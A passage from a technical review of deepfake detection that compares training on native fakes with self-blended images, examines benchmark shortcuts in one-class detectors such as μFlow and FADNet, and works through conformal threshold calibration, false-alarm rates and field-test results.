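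Training on fakes that contain blending does not guarantee a high score either. *DeepFake Doctor* lists five video programs in the first version of DeepSpeak: three variants of the face-swapping program FaceFusion and the lip-sync programs Wav2Lip and Video Retalking. All five alter part of an existing video, but training on their output gave a mean of only 82.0%.

The network trained on v1.1 scored 61.7% on the face swaps in Celeb-DF-v2, compared with 86.4% after training on self-blended images. The position of the edits may be part of the reason. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that the two lip-sync programs supply 54% of the training fakes in v1.1, and these programs change only the area around the mouth. A network that learns to examine the mouth could easily miss the edge of a swapped face.

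Video resolution is another possible shortcut. In the second version of DeepSpeak, the authentic videos measure 640 × 480 or 1280 × 720 pixels, but *PIA* (2025) notes that some fakes measure 512 × 512. Resizing every face crop to 224 × 224 shrinks crops from different resolutions by different amounts, which changes their sharpness. A network could reach 99.6% on DeepSpeak by recognising these differences, without learning much about forgery. On DFDM, a set of face swaps from five programs, the same network scored 31.6%, worse than guessing. The version trained on self-blended images scored 98.3%. It could not have used resolution, because each self-blended image comes from the same file as its authentic partner.

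Most plausibly, native fakes transfer well when they match the authentic videos in everything except the forgery and when other generators leave similar traces. FF++ comes close to meeting both conditions. A researcher could separate the two by keeping only the DeepSpeak fakes that have an original, saving each fake and its original at the same size and compression, and training again. If the mean stayed near 68%, the cause would be dissimilar traces.

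Even on FF++, where the two kinds of fake nearly tied overall, their results differed by test set. Training on self-blended images gave the higher score on nine of the 14 test sets, but never by more than four points. Training on native fakes gave the higher score on the other five, including by 11.9 points on DeepSpeak v1.1 and 8.1 on Celeb-DF++. Half of the FF++ fakes are reenactments, and both of these test sets contain faces with altered expressions or lip movements. The native fakes probably contain some evidence of such changes that self-blending does not reproduce.

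### Older and newer training sets

Yermakov and colleagues tested whether training on more recent fakes improves GenD by training it separately on FF++ (2019), FFIW (2021) and the second version of DeepSpeak (2025). FF++ gave the best results overall, often even on recent test sets, while DeepSpeak transferred poorly to older ones. They concluded that academic datasets have not become steadily harder and that training data should include both old and new deepfake methods.

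In the later experiment with the same three datasets, Perception Encoder scored 85.9% on Celeb-DF++ and 95.4% on IDForge, a 2024 dataset, after training on native fakes from FF++. After training on DeepSpeak v2.0, it scored 71.1% and 48.5%.

Age is probably not the cause, though. Training on DeepSpeak's authentic faces, with self-blended images as the fakes, gave a mean of 90.0%, slightly higher than with FF++'s authentic faces. Recent footage is therefore usable, and the weakness lies in the native fakes or in how they differ from the authentic videos. A dataset's release date is also a poor guide to the age of its generators. DeepSpeak v1.1 came out in 2024 but uses Wav2Lip, which also made many of the fakes in FakeAVCeleb, a dataset from 2021. Unfamiliar footage can be a problem even when the network has trained on one of the generators. The network trained on DeepSpeak v1.1's own fakes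 scored 80.7% on FakeAVCeleb, while the one trained on self-blended fakes scored 94.6%.

Researchers have to apply several programs to the same videos to study generators separately from footage. Brodarič, Štruc and Peer (2024), in *Cross-Dataset Deepfake Detection*, did this with FF++. They used the four usual programs and FaceShifter, and added InsightFace, a more recent face-swapping program, and DiffFace, which swaps faces with a diffusion model. They trained Xception on one program at a time and tested it on all seven. The means in the last column are calculated from their published AUROCs.

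| Program used for training | On new fakes from the same program | Mean on the six other programs |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralTextures | 98.6% | 76.4% |
| DeepFakes | 99.7% | 72.2% |
| Face2Face | 99.0% | 71.4% |
| FaceSwap | 99.6% | 67.2% |
| InsightFace | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| FaceShifter | 99.7% | 63.5% |
| DiffFace | 99.6% | 56.2% |

Xception is a much weaker network than Perception Encoder, so the pattern matters more than the absolute scores. Training on fakes from the only diffusion program gave the worst results, even though the footage was the same for every program.

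Transfer between two programs can also work in only one direction. Xception scored 93.7% on DiffFace after training on FaceShifter, but 61.3% on FaceShifter after training on DiffFace. This could happen if the two programs share a faint trace and DiffFace also leaves an obvious one. A network trained on FaceShifter would have to learn the shared trace, which DiffFace's fakes also contain, while a network trained on DiffFace could rely on the obvious trace, which FaceShifter's fakes lack. Training on a newer, more sophisticated program therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognise fakes from an older one.

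Brodarič and colleagues also tested a ready-made detector trained on self-blended images. It averaged 76.6% over the seven programs. The Xception networks averaged less on programs they had not trained on, except the one trained on NeuralTextures, which was about equal. But the detector scored only 57.1% on DiffFace, where the six Xception networks each trained on one of the other programs averaged 71.7%. Training on self-blended images therefore works well on average, but for detecting a particular generator it can work worse than training on another generator's output. The exact figures are uncertain because the detector did much worse on the FF++ programs than Shiohara and Yamasaki had reported, so the test images may have been processed differently.

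### Results by type of fake

The finished detectors are nearly equal overall. On the 15 datasets in the Alpha Blending study, BlenD averaged 91.3% without any native fakes in training, and GenD with Perception Encoder averaged 90.4% after training on those in FF++. BlenD did better on 11 of the 15, but the difference ranged from 11.3 points in BlenD's favour on the Korean dataset KoDF to 10.5 in GenD's on Celeb-DF++. This variation gives the mean difference a standard error of about 1.3 points, so BlenD's 0.9-point lead could easily disappear with different test sets.

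BlenD also uses a larger pretrained network and more varied authentic faces than the original self-blended detector, which averaged 81.2% on the same tests. These two changes, which required no generator output in training, improved the average by ten times BlenD's lead over GenD.

Yermakov and colleagues broke down their results on the three hardest datasets by the type of fake or the program that made it. The AUROCs for individual programs in DeepSpeak v2.0 follow.

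| Dataset and fakes | BlenD | GenD |
|---|---|---|
| RedFace, face swaps | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| RedFace, edited features such as hair or age | 76.3% | 84.6% |
| RedFace, reenactments | 80.3% | 59.6% |
| RedFace, fully synthetic faces | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Celeb-DF++, face swaps | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Celeb-DF++, reenactments | 66.2% | 90.8% |
| Celeb-DF++, talking faces | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| DeepSpeak, Diff2Lip (lip-sync) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
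| DeepSpeak, LatentSync (lip-sync) | 88.4% | 83.1% |
| DeepSpeak, FaceFusion (face swap) | 88.3% | 94.6% |
| DeepSpeak, HelloMeme (avatar) | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| DeepSpeak, MEMO (avatar) | 62.3% | 68.8% |
| DeepSpeak, LivePortrait (avatar) | 55.0% | 64.4% |

GenD leads in nine of the 13 rows, and its mean over them is one point higher than BlenD's.

BlenD gets its best result on DeepSpeak's Diff2Lip videos. Diff2Lip generates the mouth with a diffusion model but leaves a visible seam when it pastes the mouth back into the frame. BlenD's worst result is also from DeepSpeak, on LivePortrait's avatars, which have no such seam. It does hardly better than chance on them.

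Detectors can rank differently on the same category of fake in different datasets. BlenD beats GenD by 21 points on the reenactments in RedFace but loses by 25 on those in Celeb-DF++. A team that needs to detect reenactments should therefore test detectors on fakes from the programs it expects to encounter.

### Scores below 50%

GenD scored 23.9% on fully synthetic faces, which means it ranked most of them as more authentic than real faces, as AVH-Align did with the fakes in BabelFake. Its scores reflect an actual difference between the two groups, but in the wrong direction.

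Its training probably explains this. A network trained on FF++ associates forgery with mismatches within an image, such as a difference in sharpness between the face and its surroundings. Authentic photographs also have a few, from causes like shallow focus, make-up and retouching. A face produced entirely by one generator may have fewer. Such faces would then resemble generator B's in the one-feature example, which differed from authentic faces in the opposite direction from generator A's.

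Reversing the score would raise the 23.9% result to 76.1%, but it would also lower the result on RedFace's face swaps from 99.6% to 0.4%, so the user would have to know the type of fake before deciding whether to reverse it.

At a threshold that rarely flags authentic faces, a detector can catch a smaller share of fakes than its AUROC suggests. If the scores of authentic faces follow N(0,1) and those of fakes follow N(m,1), the AUROC is Φ(m/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUROC of 23.9% then corresponds to m = −1.0, and a threshold that flags 5% of authentic faces would catch about 0.4% of the fakes. Under the same assumption and at the same 5% rate, BlenD would catch about 20% of the fully synthetic faces in RedFace, 7% of LivePortrait's avatars and 90% of Diff2Lip's fakes.

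A benchmark can easily hide such a weakness. If all the fakes are compared with the same authentic faces, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the separate types, weighted by the number of fakes of each type:

AUROC = Σₖ wₖ · AUROCₖ,

where wₖ is the share of fakes that belong to type k. With RedFace's figures, a test set of 90% face swaps and 10% fully synthetic faces would give GenD 92.0% and BlenD 85.5%. With equal numbers of both, GenD would have 61.8% and BlenD 79.3%. BlenD takes the lead once fully synthetic faces make up more than about 21% of the fakes. The makers of a benchmark may choose that share for convenience, and it can decide which detector comes first.

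### μFlow on fully synthetic images

The tests of μFlow, the one-class detector based on a normalizing flow, used only fully synthetic faces as fakes. Its designers compared it with supervised detectors on 19 generators in three groups: generative adversarial networks (GANs), closed-source diffusion models and open-source diffusion models. They trained each supervised detector on fakes from one group and tested it on the other two, then trained it again on a mixture and tested it on generators outside the mixture.

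The table gives accuracy for D³, the best supervised detector after mixed training, and for LAA-Net, the best detector trained on pseudo-fakes.

| Detector and its training fakes | GANs | Closed-source diffusion | Open-source diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D³, GANs | not tested | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| D³, closed-source diffusion | 75.1% | not tested | 98.6% |
| D³, open-source diffusion | 71.1% | 99.7% | not tested |
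| D³, mixture | 90.4% | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| LAA-Net, pseudo-fakes | 86.0% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| μFlow, none | 90.3% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

Supervised training worked very well within a family of generators. After training on one group of diffusion models, D³ recognised images from the other group more accurately than μFlow did. It generalised much less well between GANs and diffusion models. Training on a mixture solved most of that problem and raised D³'s average to 92.6%, compared with 94.7% for μFlow. Training without fakes therefore has an advantage of 15 points or more over supervised training on a poorly chosen set of generators, and about two points over supervised training on a varied set.

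Even those two points may come from the position of the threshold. The average AUROCs in *μFlow* are 94.7% for μFlow and 94.5% for D³, which suggests that the two rank images about equally well. But μFlow's AUROC is within 0.1 points of its accuracy in every group of generators. That is what one would get by calculating the AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores, because it then equals

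(true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2,

which is the accuracy on a test with equal numbers of authentic and fake images. If this happened, μFlow's true AUROC is probably higher, and the published figures don't show which detector ranks images better.

LAA-Net averaged 83.0%, almost 12 points below μFlow. The test puts it at a disadvantage because it detects small traces of blending, which these images do not contain. Given that, its score is surprisingly high. LAA-Net may respond to a trace that generators and blending both leave, or to a difference between the image collections that is unrelated to either.

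The second possibility affects every result in the table. μFlow's designers trained it on authentic portraits from FFHQ, then tested it on authentic images from CelebA-HQ and fakes mostly from a third collection, WILD. These collections may differ in cropping, lighting, background, image size and compression. μFlow can score well simply by rating CelebA-HQ images as more similar to FFHQ than WILD images are. Its general-purpose image features could capture many of these differences.

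The lower accuracy on GANs would fit this explanation. FFHQ first appeared alongside StyleGAN, and a GAN trained on such portraits learns to imitate their cropping and lighting as well as their faces. Its images may therefore resemble the authentic collection more closely than images made from text prompts do. But GAN images could also be harder for μFlow to detect for reasons related to forgery, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove this explanation.

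The design is stricter than usual in one respect, because a one-class detector might have mistaken CelebA-HQ's unfamiliar images for fakes. μFlow apparently rarely did, which is useful evidence about false alarms on one new collection. The result doesn't show that μFlow would still detect the fakes if they had the same cropping, size and compression as the authentic images.

### FADNet and the FFHQ portraits

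FADNet, which learns to separate authentic portraits from heavily altered copies, has the highest published average accuracy of the real-only detectors discussed here. Jiang and colleagues report 96.63% over two benchmarks, DF40 and a set of synthetic Asian faces called ASFD. The tests include face swaps, reenactments and fully synthetic faces. FADNet also recognised 1,000 images from FLUX.2, a recent generator, with 97.1% accuracy, although all the images were the same size and came from a single prompt, "a human face".

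FADNet's accuracy varies more between generators than its average suggests. On e4e, a program that recreates a photograph with StyleGAN so that a user can edit it, FADNet's accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 81.5% for the supervised detector MoE-FFD. On DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model outside the two benchmarks, FADNet's accuracy was 50.8%. When set to flag no more than 1% of authentic faces in that test, it caught fewer than 3% of the fakes.

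The main difficulty is that the authentic faces in both training and testing came from FFHQ. The two sets contain different photographs, but FADNet could have learned what an FFHQ portrait looks like. A frame from a video altered with FaceSwap or Wav2Lip may differ from a carefully cropped portrait in sharpness and framing as well as compression. FADNet's accuracy was exactly 99.5% on 16 of the 42 entries in the DF40 results, including FaceSwap, which probably means that it caught every fake and flagged the same 1% of authentic portraits as fake each time.

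The published results make it possible to estimate how much the familiar portraits helped. On a test with equal numbers of authentic and fake images,

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 and F1 = 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates and "fake" is the positive class. Two equations are enough to find two unknowns. On FaceSwap, MoE-FFD had an accuracy of 84.8% and an F1 score of 86.8%, which gives a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 30%. Its results on other programs, including e4e, also give a false-positive rate of about 30%, as they should if the authentic images and the threshold stay the same. The corresponding rate is about 18% for CNN Spot and 42% for IDCNet, two other supervised detectors.

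MoE-FFD therefore caught all the FaceSwap fakes, as FADNet did. Its accuracy was 15 points lower only because it flagged so many FFHQ portraits as fake. FADNet had the advantage of training on similar portraits and using a threshold chosen on DF40, so part of its lead over the supervised detectors reflects a better fit to these authentic faces rather than a better ability to detect fakes. The comparison with DIRE is even less informative, because DIRE's accuracy A and F1 score almost always satisfy F1 = 2A/(1 + A), the relation for a test that contains only fakes. For example, an accuracy of 6.0% goes with an F1 score of 11.3%.

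FADNet's accuracy on DF40 fell from 95.3% to 82.8% when DINOv2, a large pretrained encoder, replaced ResNet-50. Jiang and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 is less sensitive to fine texture and frequency patterns. Generators leave traces in these patterns, but so do cameras, resizing and compression, so the drop fits either explanation of FADNet's success.

### Separating forgery from the image collection

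Testing both detectors on a third group of images would settle the question. These would be authentic faces from the same source as the fakes, processed in the same way. For a face swap, this means the original video frame, cropped and compressed in the same way as the swapped one.

| Test images | Expected score if the detector finds forgery | Expected score if it recognises the collection |
|---|---|---|
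| Authentic faces from the training collection | Low | Low |
| Authentic faces from the source of the fakes | Low | High |
| Fakes | High | High |

The result can be expressed as two AUROCs. The first compares the fakes with their own originals and should be high. The second compares those originals, labeled as fakes, with authentic faces from the training collection and should be near 50%. If FADNet scored 99% on the second comparison, its 99.5% accuracy on FaceSwap would be no evidence that it can detect face swaps. Intermediate results show how much of the apparent performance remains when the detector can no longer use the source collection to separate fakes from authentic faces.

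Fully synthetic images have no originals, so μFlow needs a different version of the test. For an open-source latent diffusion model, a researcher can pass CelebA-HQ portraits through the model's autoencoder, as Sundara Rajan and colleagues did to make training pairs, and save the originals and the reconstructions at the same size and compression. A high score would show that the detector responds to at least one kind of trace the generator leaves, but a low score would not prove that it fails on fully synthetic images, because the reconstructions lack traces of the denoising process.

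Closed-source generators usually don't give access to their autoencoders. The best available check for these generators is to use authentic portraits from several collections, give every image the same crop, size and file format, and report the results for each collection separately. If μFlow separates the same set of fakes from CelebA-HQ but not from other portraits, the choice of collection affects the result more than the forgery does.

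This problem affects the comparison between BlenD and GenD less, because each test set supplies its own authentic faces and neither detector trained on those sets. The unusual file sizes in DeepSpeak v2.0 show that some of the problem remains. But the differences between authentic and fake files are the same for both detectors, and nothing in BlenD's training would teach it to associate a particular file size with forgery.

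## Setting a threshold that holds on new sources of faces

The user of a detector has to decide which scores count as fake. AUROC doesn't identify a threshold because it summarizes performance across all of them. Known fakes are an unreliable basis for setting one because they don't include samples from future generators. Authentic faces from the user's own cameras or website are much easier to collect, and several rules set the threshold from those alone.

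### Thresholds from authentic faces alone

The simplest rule assumes that anomaly scores follow a normal distribution. μFlow's designers take the mean m and standard deviation σ of the scores of their authentic training faces and set

τ = m + z·σ,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. They use α = 0.01, which makes z 2.33 and should flag 1% of authentic faces.

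However, anomaly scores are often not normally distributed. If a detector's features are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which has a long upper tail. With ten features, its mean is 10 and its standard deviation 4.47, so τ is 20.4, and 2.6% of authentic faces exceed it. With 100 features, the same calculation gives 1.6%. Setting τ from the scores of training faces pushes even more new authentic faces above it, because a model fits the faces it was trained on better than new ones.

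The accuracies in *μFlow* suggest that the formula was also inaccurate in practice. Accuracy fell from 93.9% with α = 0.05 to 89.7% with α = 0.10. The threshold is lower at α = 0.10, so the detector catches at least as many fakes, and the drop must come from extra false alarms. If half the test images were authentic, the false-positive rate rose by at least 8.4 percentage points, while the formula predicts a rise of 5. With the same split, the 96.9% accuracy on open-source diffusion images at the chosen setting of α = 0.01 is compatible with any false-positive rate up to 6.2%.

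An empirical quantile avoids the normal assumption. The user scores authentic faces that played no part in training and puts the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. Conformal calibration adds a small correction that turns this into a guarantee. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies it to machine-written text and *ConformalGuard* (2026) to phishing messages, and both calibrate on the authentic class alone. For faces, the steps are:

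1. Set aside n authentic faces that the detector has not trained on.
2. Sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α) and round it up.
4. Flag a new face if its score is higher than the k-th lowest.

With 999 faces and α = 0.01, k is 990. A new authentic face from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The rule flags it only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any detector, good or bad.

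A 1% threshold needs at least 99 calibration faces, because with fewer k is larger than n. More are better, since the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the user might have drawn. The actual false-positive rate for one particular set varies around 1%:

| Calibration faces | Range that contains the actual rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 99 | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
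| 9,999 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new face with the calibration faces would not change the probability of any outcome. Independent samples from one source meet this condition, but many frames from the same few videos do not, because they resemble each other more than they resemble a frame from a new video. Using one score per video and one video per person is safer. Changing the camera after calibration also breaks the condition.

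The guarantee doesn't cover fakes. A detector that returned random numbers would satisfy it and catch only 1% of fakes. *ConformalGuard* likewise notes that calibration selects an operating point and does not improve the order of the scores. In the one-feature example, the one-class rule flagged exactly 5% of authentic faces but caught only 0.01% of generator C's fakes. Measuring the true-positive rate always requires fakes.

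Conformal calibration works just as well on the scores of a supervised detector, so being able to set a threshold without fakes is not a reason to prefer one-class training.

### Default cut-offs and FADNet's 0.691

A supervised detector's default threshold, a 50% probability of being fake, suits only faces with the same share of fakes as the training data. FF++ has four fakes for every authentic video. If a network trained on it is used where only 0.5% of faces are fake, a face is more likely fake than authentic only when the network's output exceeds a probability of 99.87%, or odds of 796 to 1. Few networks estimate probabilities that accurately, so a threshold set using authentic faces is usually safer.

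FADNet's fixed threshold of 0.691 comes from labelled fakes and may not suit other fakes. Jiang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 on the DF40 validation images, kept the one with the best accuracy and F1 score, and used it unchanged on the other test sets.

FADNet's accuracy on DeepFloyd IF was close to chance, but its average precision was 82.7%, compared with about 50% for a random ranking of equal numbers of authentic and fake faces. Many of the fakes evidently scored higher than most authentic faces but still below the threshold of 0.691. Calibrating on authentic portraits would not have helped much, because 0.691 already flags only about 1% of FFHQ portraits. The user would have to accept more false alarms to catch more of these fakes.

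### What an alarm is worth

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how rare fakes are. The supplement from Yermakov and colleagues lists GenD's true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. These true-positive rates refer to fakes, although the supplement's average-precision scores treat authentic videos as the positive class. This follows from the results on Celeb-DF-v2, which has 340 fakes and 178 authentic videos. Forensics Adapter's true-positive rate there is 55.3%, which matches 188 of the fakes but no whole number of the authentic videos.

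The DINOv3 version of GenD catches an average of 49.5% of fakes at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 69.3% at 5%. Suppose a website checks 100,000 faces, of which 500 are fake. Each face has its own video, because GenD's rates are per video. If π is the share of fakes, the share of alarms that are correct is

π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR].

| False-positive rate and test set | Fakes caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
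|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, mean of 14 datasets | 248 | 995 | 1 in 5 |
| 5%, mean of 14 datasets | 347 | 4,975 | 1 in 15 |
| 1%, DFDM (best result) | 482 | 995 | 1 in 3 |
| 1%, DeepSpeak v2.0 (worst result) | 73 | 995 | 1 in 15 |

Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% catches 99 more fakes and adds 3,980 false alarms, or about 40 for each extra fake. Even if a detector caught all 500 fakes, only a third of its alarms would be correct at a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector that catches 49.5% of the fakes would need a false-positive rate of 0.25% for half its alarms to be correct.

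The usual test sets are too small to measure a 1% false-positive rate reliably. One percent of the 178 authentic videos in Celeb-DF-v2 is fewer than two videos, so one or two unusual people determine the threshold. At that false-positive rate, GenD's true-positive rate on Celeb-DF-v2 is 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points over five training runs. Its AUROC is 92.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points.

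AUROC can also be a poor guide to which detector works best at a strict threshold. On FaceShifter, Effort has an AUROC of 91.2% and Forensics Adapter 82.0%. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, Effort catches 15.7% of the fakes and Forensics Adapter 28.6%. This dataset has only 140 authentic videos, so the reversal could be partly due to chance.

All these rates apply only when the threshold is refitted to the authentic videos of each test set. A user who keeps the same threshold for every source will get a different false-positive rate on each.

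### When the authentic faces change

In the one-feature example, the rule learned from generator A has a false-positive rate of 1% when it flags values above 2.33, and the one-class rule has the same rate when it flags values above 2.58 or below −2.58. A new source of faces can change these rates. A noisier camera might raise the feature's mean among authentic faces from 0 to 1, a smoothing filter might lower it to −1, and a mixture of phones might increase the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5.

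| New authentic faces | Flagged by the rule learned from A | Flagged by the one-class rule |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 1% |
| Mean rises to 1 | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Mean falls to −1 | 0.04% | 5.8% |
| Standard deviation rises to 1.5 | 6.0% | 8.6% |

The one-class detector raises more false alarms whether authentic faces from a new source look more or less like fakes, because it can't distinguish an unfamiliar camera from a forgery. The supervised detector raises more only when authentic faces look more like the fakes it trained on. If a smoothing filter makes them look less like those fakes, false alarms almost stop. The filter would probably smooth fakes too, and the detector would then miss more of them, so the drop in false alarms may be mistaken for an improvement.

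All of this can happen without changing the AUROC. Suppose the scores of authentic faces and fakes are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold catches 49.5% of fakes at a false-positive rate of 1%. If new compression then raises every score by 1, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but false alarms in the example with 100,000 faces rise from 995 to about 9,200. The detector also catches more fakes, about 420, although only one alarm in 23 is correct.

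Shortcuts can cause much larger errors in a supervised detector, as with the pulse detectors that labelled nearly all the authentic videos in FF++ as fake.

*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) compared the frequency content of political deepfakes and authentic media collected from social networks with that of laboratory datasets. The authentic media differed substantially from the authentic material that researchers normally use to make deepfakes, and the fakes differed even more.

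A detector's own uncertainty may not warn the user of such a change. In *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection* (2026), a conformal measure of uncertainty had a mean correlation of 0.405 with the errors of 11 networks on FF++. The paper's combined uncertainty score had a correlation of only 0.116 when tested across datasets, which accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in errors. These are different measures, so the gap does not show exactly how much was lost.

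### RealID

In *Learning Real Facial Concepts for Independent Deepfake Detection*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present RealID, a supervised detector designed to reduce false alarms on new datasets. They observed that detectors trained on FF++ tend to mistake authentic faces for fakes on other datasets more often than they mistake fakes for authentic faces. They attribute this to the training data, in which authentic faces are too similar, and to the classifier, which learns to detect signs of forgery and labels a face authentic only if it finds none. An authentic face can then trigger a false alarm if it has noise or blur like that in the training fakes.

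RealID's first component is a memory of several prototypes, each a feature vector that represents one kind of authentic face. In every training batch, the program assigns each authentic face to the most similar prototype. It then moves each prototype m towards its assigned faces,

m ← (m + Σ vⱼfⱼ) / ‖m + Σ vⱼfⱼ‖,

where fⱼ is a face's feature vector and vⱼ is a weight that is larger for more similar faces. One loss pulls authentic faces towards their own prototype and the average prototype, and pushes them away from a separate set of prototypes for fakes. Another keeps each face closer to its own prototype than to the next nearest, so that the prototypes do not merge. Deep SVDD, by contrast, pulls all authentic faces towards one centre, which suits a narrow training set but leaves little room for new kinds of authentic face.

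RealID's second component gives the classifier four outputs, two of them spare. With only two outputs that add up to 1, the probability of "real" can rise only if the probability of "fake" falls. An extra loss pulls the probability of the wrong class towards one of the spare outputs. Liu and colleagues intend this to let the network score evidence of authenticity separately from evidence of forgery.

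After training on FF++, RealID had a mean AUROC of 91.1% on five other datasets, compared with 89.3% for self-blended images and 73.2% for EfficientNet alone, which is the network inside RealID. The abstract calls the 1.74-point lead over self-blended images an improvement in accuracy, but it is a difference in AUROC.

The two components appear to have nearly the same effect. On Celeb-DF, AUROC rose from 64.6% to 94.9% with the memory alone, to 93.8% with the new classifier alone and to 95.2% with both. Changes this different would not normally give almost identical gains of about 30 points, so something they share, such as a difference in training from the plain EfficientNet, may explain part of the improvement.

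The evidence for fewer false alarms is weaker. Liu and colleagues show two-dimensional plots in which RealID misclassifies fewer authentic faces than the detector trained on self-blended images. The AUROCs cannot confirm this, because they would not change if every score on a new dataset rose by the same amount. A direct test would be to fix the threshold on FF++ and count the authentic faces each detector flags in each of the other datasets.

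### Which faces a detector gets wrong

A false-positive rate of 1% overall can be much higher for some people. The 300 worst errors that Yermakov and colleagues inspected suggest that mistakes are more likely with Black people, Asian people and people with glasses, and with footage that is black-and-white, poor in quality, or unusual in brightness or contrast. Some of the errors involved videos labeled authentic in the dataset even though someone had added cartoon-like effects to them.

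These examples don't prove that GenD is less accurate for any group, because a group that is common in the test data would appear often among the errors even if its error rate were average. Several test sets also contain mostly people from one region, so ethnicity may coincide with a particular camera or compression setting.

Conformal calibration does not remove such differences, because it guarantees only the average false-positive rate across all faces. If a group makes up 10% of the calibration set and has a false-positive rate of 5%, the overall rate is still 1% if everyone else's rate is 0.56%. Users should therefore apply one threshold to everyone and count false positives separately for each group, camera type and level of image quality. A reasonably precise result takes about a thousand authentic videos per group, based on the arithmetic in the table of calibration sizes.

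### Tests on circulating deepfakes

The most detailed field test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), uses 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. In 2024, social media users or users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged each item as possibly manipulated. Even the authentic items had made someone suspicious, so false-positive rates are probably higher here than on ordinary uploads.

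The first three video detectors below had AUROCs of 87% to 96% on their original test sets and 50% to 63% on this one. The rates for commercial detectors follow from their published precision and true-positive rates and the number of items in each class.

| Detector | Authentic items flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT, video | 31% | 50% |
| FTCN, video | 33% | 66% |
| Styleflow, video | 39% | 56% |
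| GenConViT after further training on this dataset | 17% | 35% |
| Best commercial video detector | about 21% | 23% |
| UFD, images | 99% | 0.1% |
| NPR, images | 22% | 71% |
| Commercial image detector with the highest AUROC | about 1% | 29% |

UFD and NPR have nearly the same AUROC, 56% and 53%, but one flags almost everything and the other misses most of the fakes because their cut-offs fall at opposite ends of the new score distributions. Recalibration would equalize their false-positive rates, but neither detector would be useful because neither ranks the images much better than chance.

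Training settings can also change the result considerably. After further training on this dataset, UFD labelled every test image as fake, and its accuracy was 63% only because 63% of the images were fake. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned the same approach more carefully and reached 81% accuracy, close to the 82% of the leading commercial detector.

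The audio-visual detector from Feng and colleagues was the only detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024 trained purely on authentic material. Its AUROC was 58%, down from 94.5% on FakeAVCeleb. Chandra and colleagues give no false-positive rate for it, but their labelling rules suggest where false alarms could come from. They label a dubbed video as authentic if they can find the undubbed original, and a heavily edited video as authentic if all its clips are real. In both kinds of video, the delay between lips and sound can change abruptly without any deepfake, so a model of normal speech would score them as suspicious.

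Ordinary editing may also confuse detectors that look for blending. Stickers, text overlays and a speaker pasted onto a new background all create mask edges, but the same rules count them as authentic if no AI was involved. Image detectors were nine percentage points less accurate on pictures with text, even after further training, although nobody has tested whether the edges are the cause.

In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such edits more systematically. They collected authentic and fake clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, and imitated the edits they found, including watermarks, subtitles, scrolling comments, stickers and retouching. They report that detectors with 99% accuracy on FF++ fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. Retouching is a particular problem for one-class detectors, because smoothing an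 authentic person's skin moves the face in the same direction as generator B's fakes.

Detectors also did poorly in other recent tests. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 deepfake images with recent generators, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUROC above 60%. Compressing or enhancing the images could significantly reduce performance. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reviews field tests of image detectors and calls their results "consistently discouraging". Most of these tests report accuracy or AUROC, which don't show how many false alarms a properly calibrated detector would have raised.

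### Recalibrating for a new source

A user who moves a detector to a new source can repeat the conformal procedure with authentic videos from that source, cropped and compressed as they would be in use. A few unnoticed fakes among these videos do little harm. In the normal model used above, calibrating on a set with 0.5% fakes raises the threshold slightly, which lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.8% and the share of fakes caught from 49.5% to 46%.

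A change in the share of faces flagged each day is a useful warning sign. In the example with 100,000 faces, the share should be about 1.2%. If it jumps to 10%, either fakes have become much more common or the authentic faces have changed, and checking a random sample of the flagged faces by hand will usually show which. A fall needs checking too, because a new filter or compression setting may be making fakes harder to detect.

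Recalibration restores the false-positive rate, but the detector may catch fewer fakes. At a 1% false-positive rate, it originally caught 37% of the fakes from generator A. If the standard deviation of the scores rises to 1.5 for both authentic faces and fakes, the threshold has to move from 2.33 to 3.49 to keep that rate, and the detector then catches only 16%. Recovering the lost detections would require better features or training on the new source.

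A user can also control the opposite error, which is accepting a fake as authentic. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) describes a method that certifies an image only if none of a chosen set of generators can reproduce it closely, and otherwise gives no verdict. Each new generator requires recalibration but no retraining. The method certifies fewer images as generators improve, however. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, 1,116 passed against a generator from 2022, but only 55 to 79 passed against generators from 2024.

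## Using both kinds of training together

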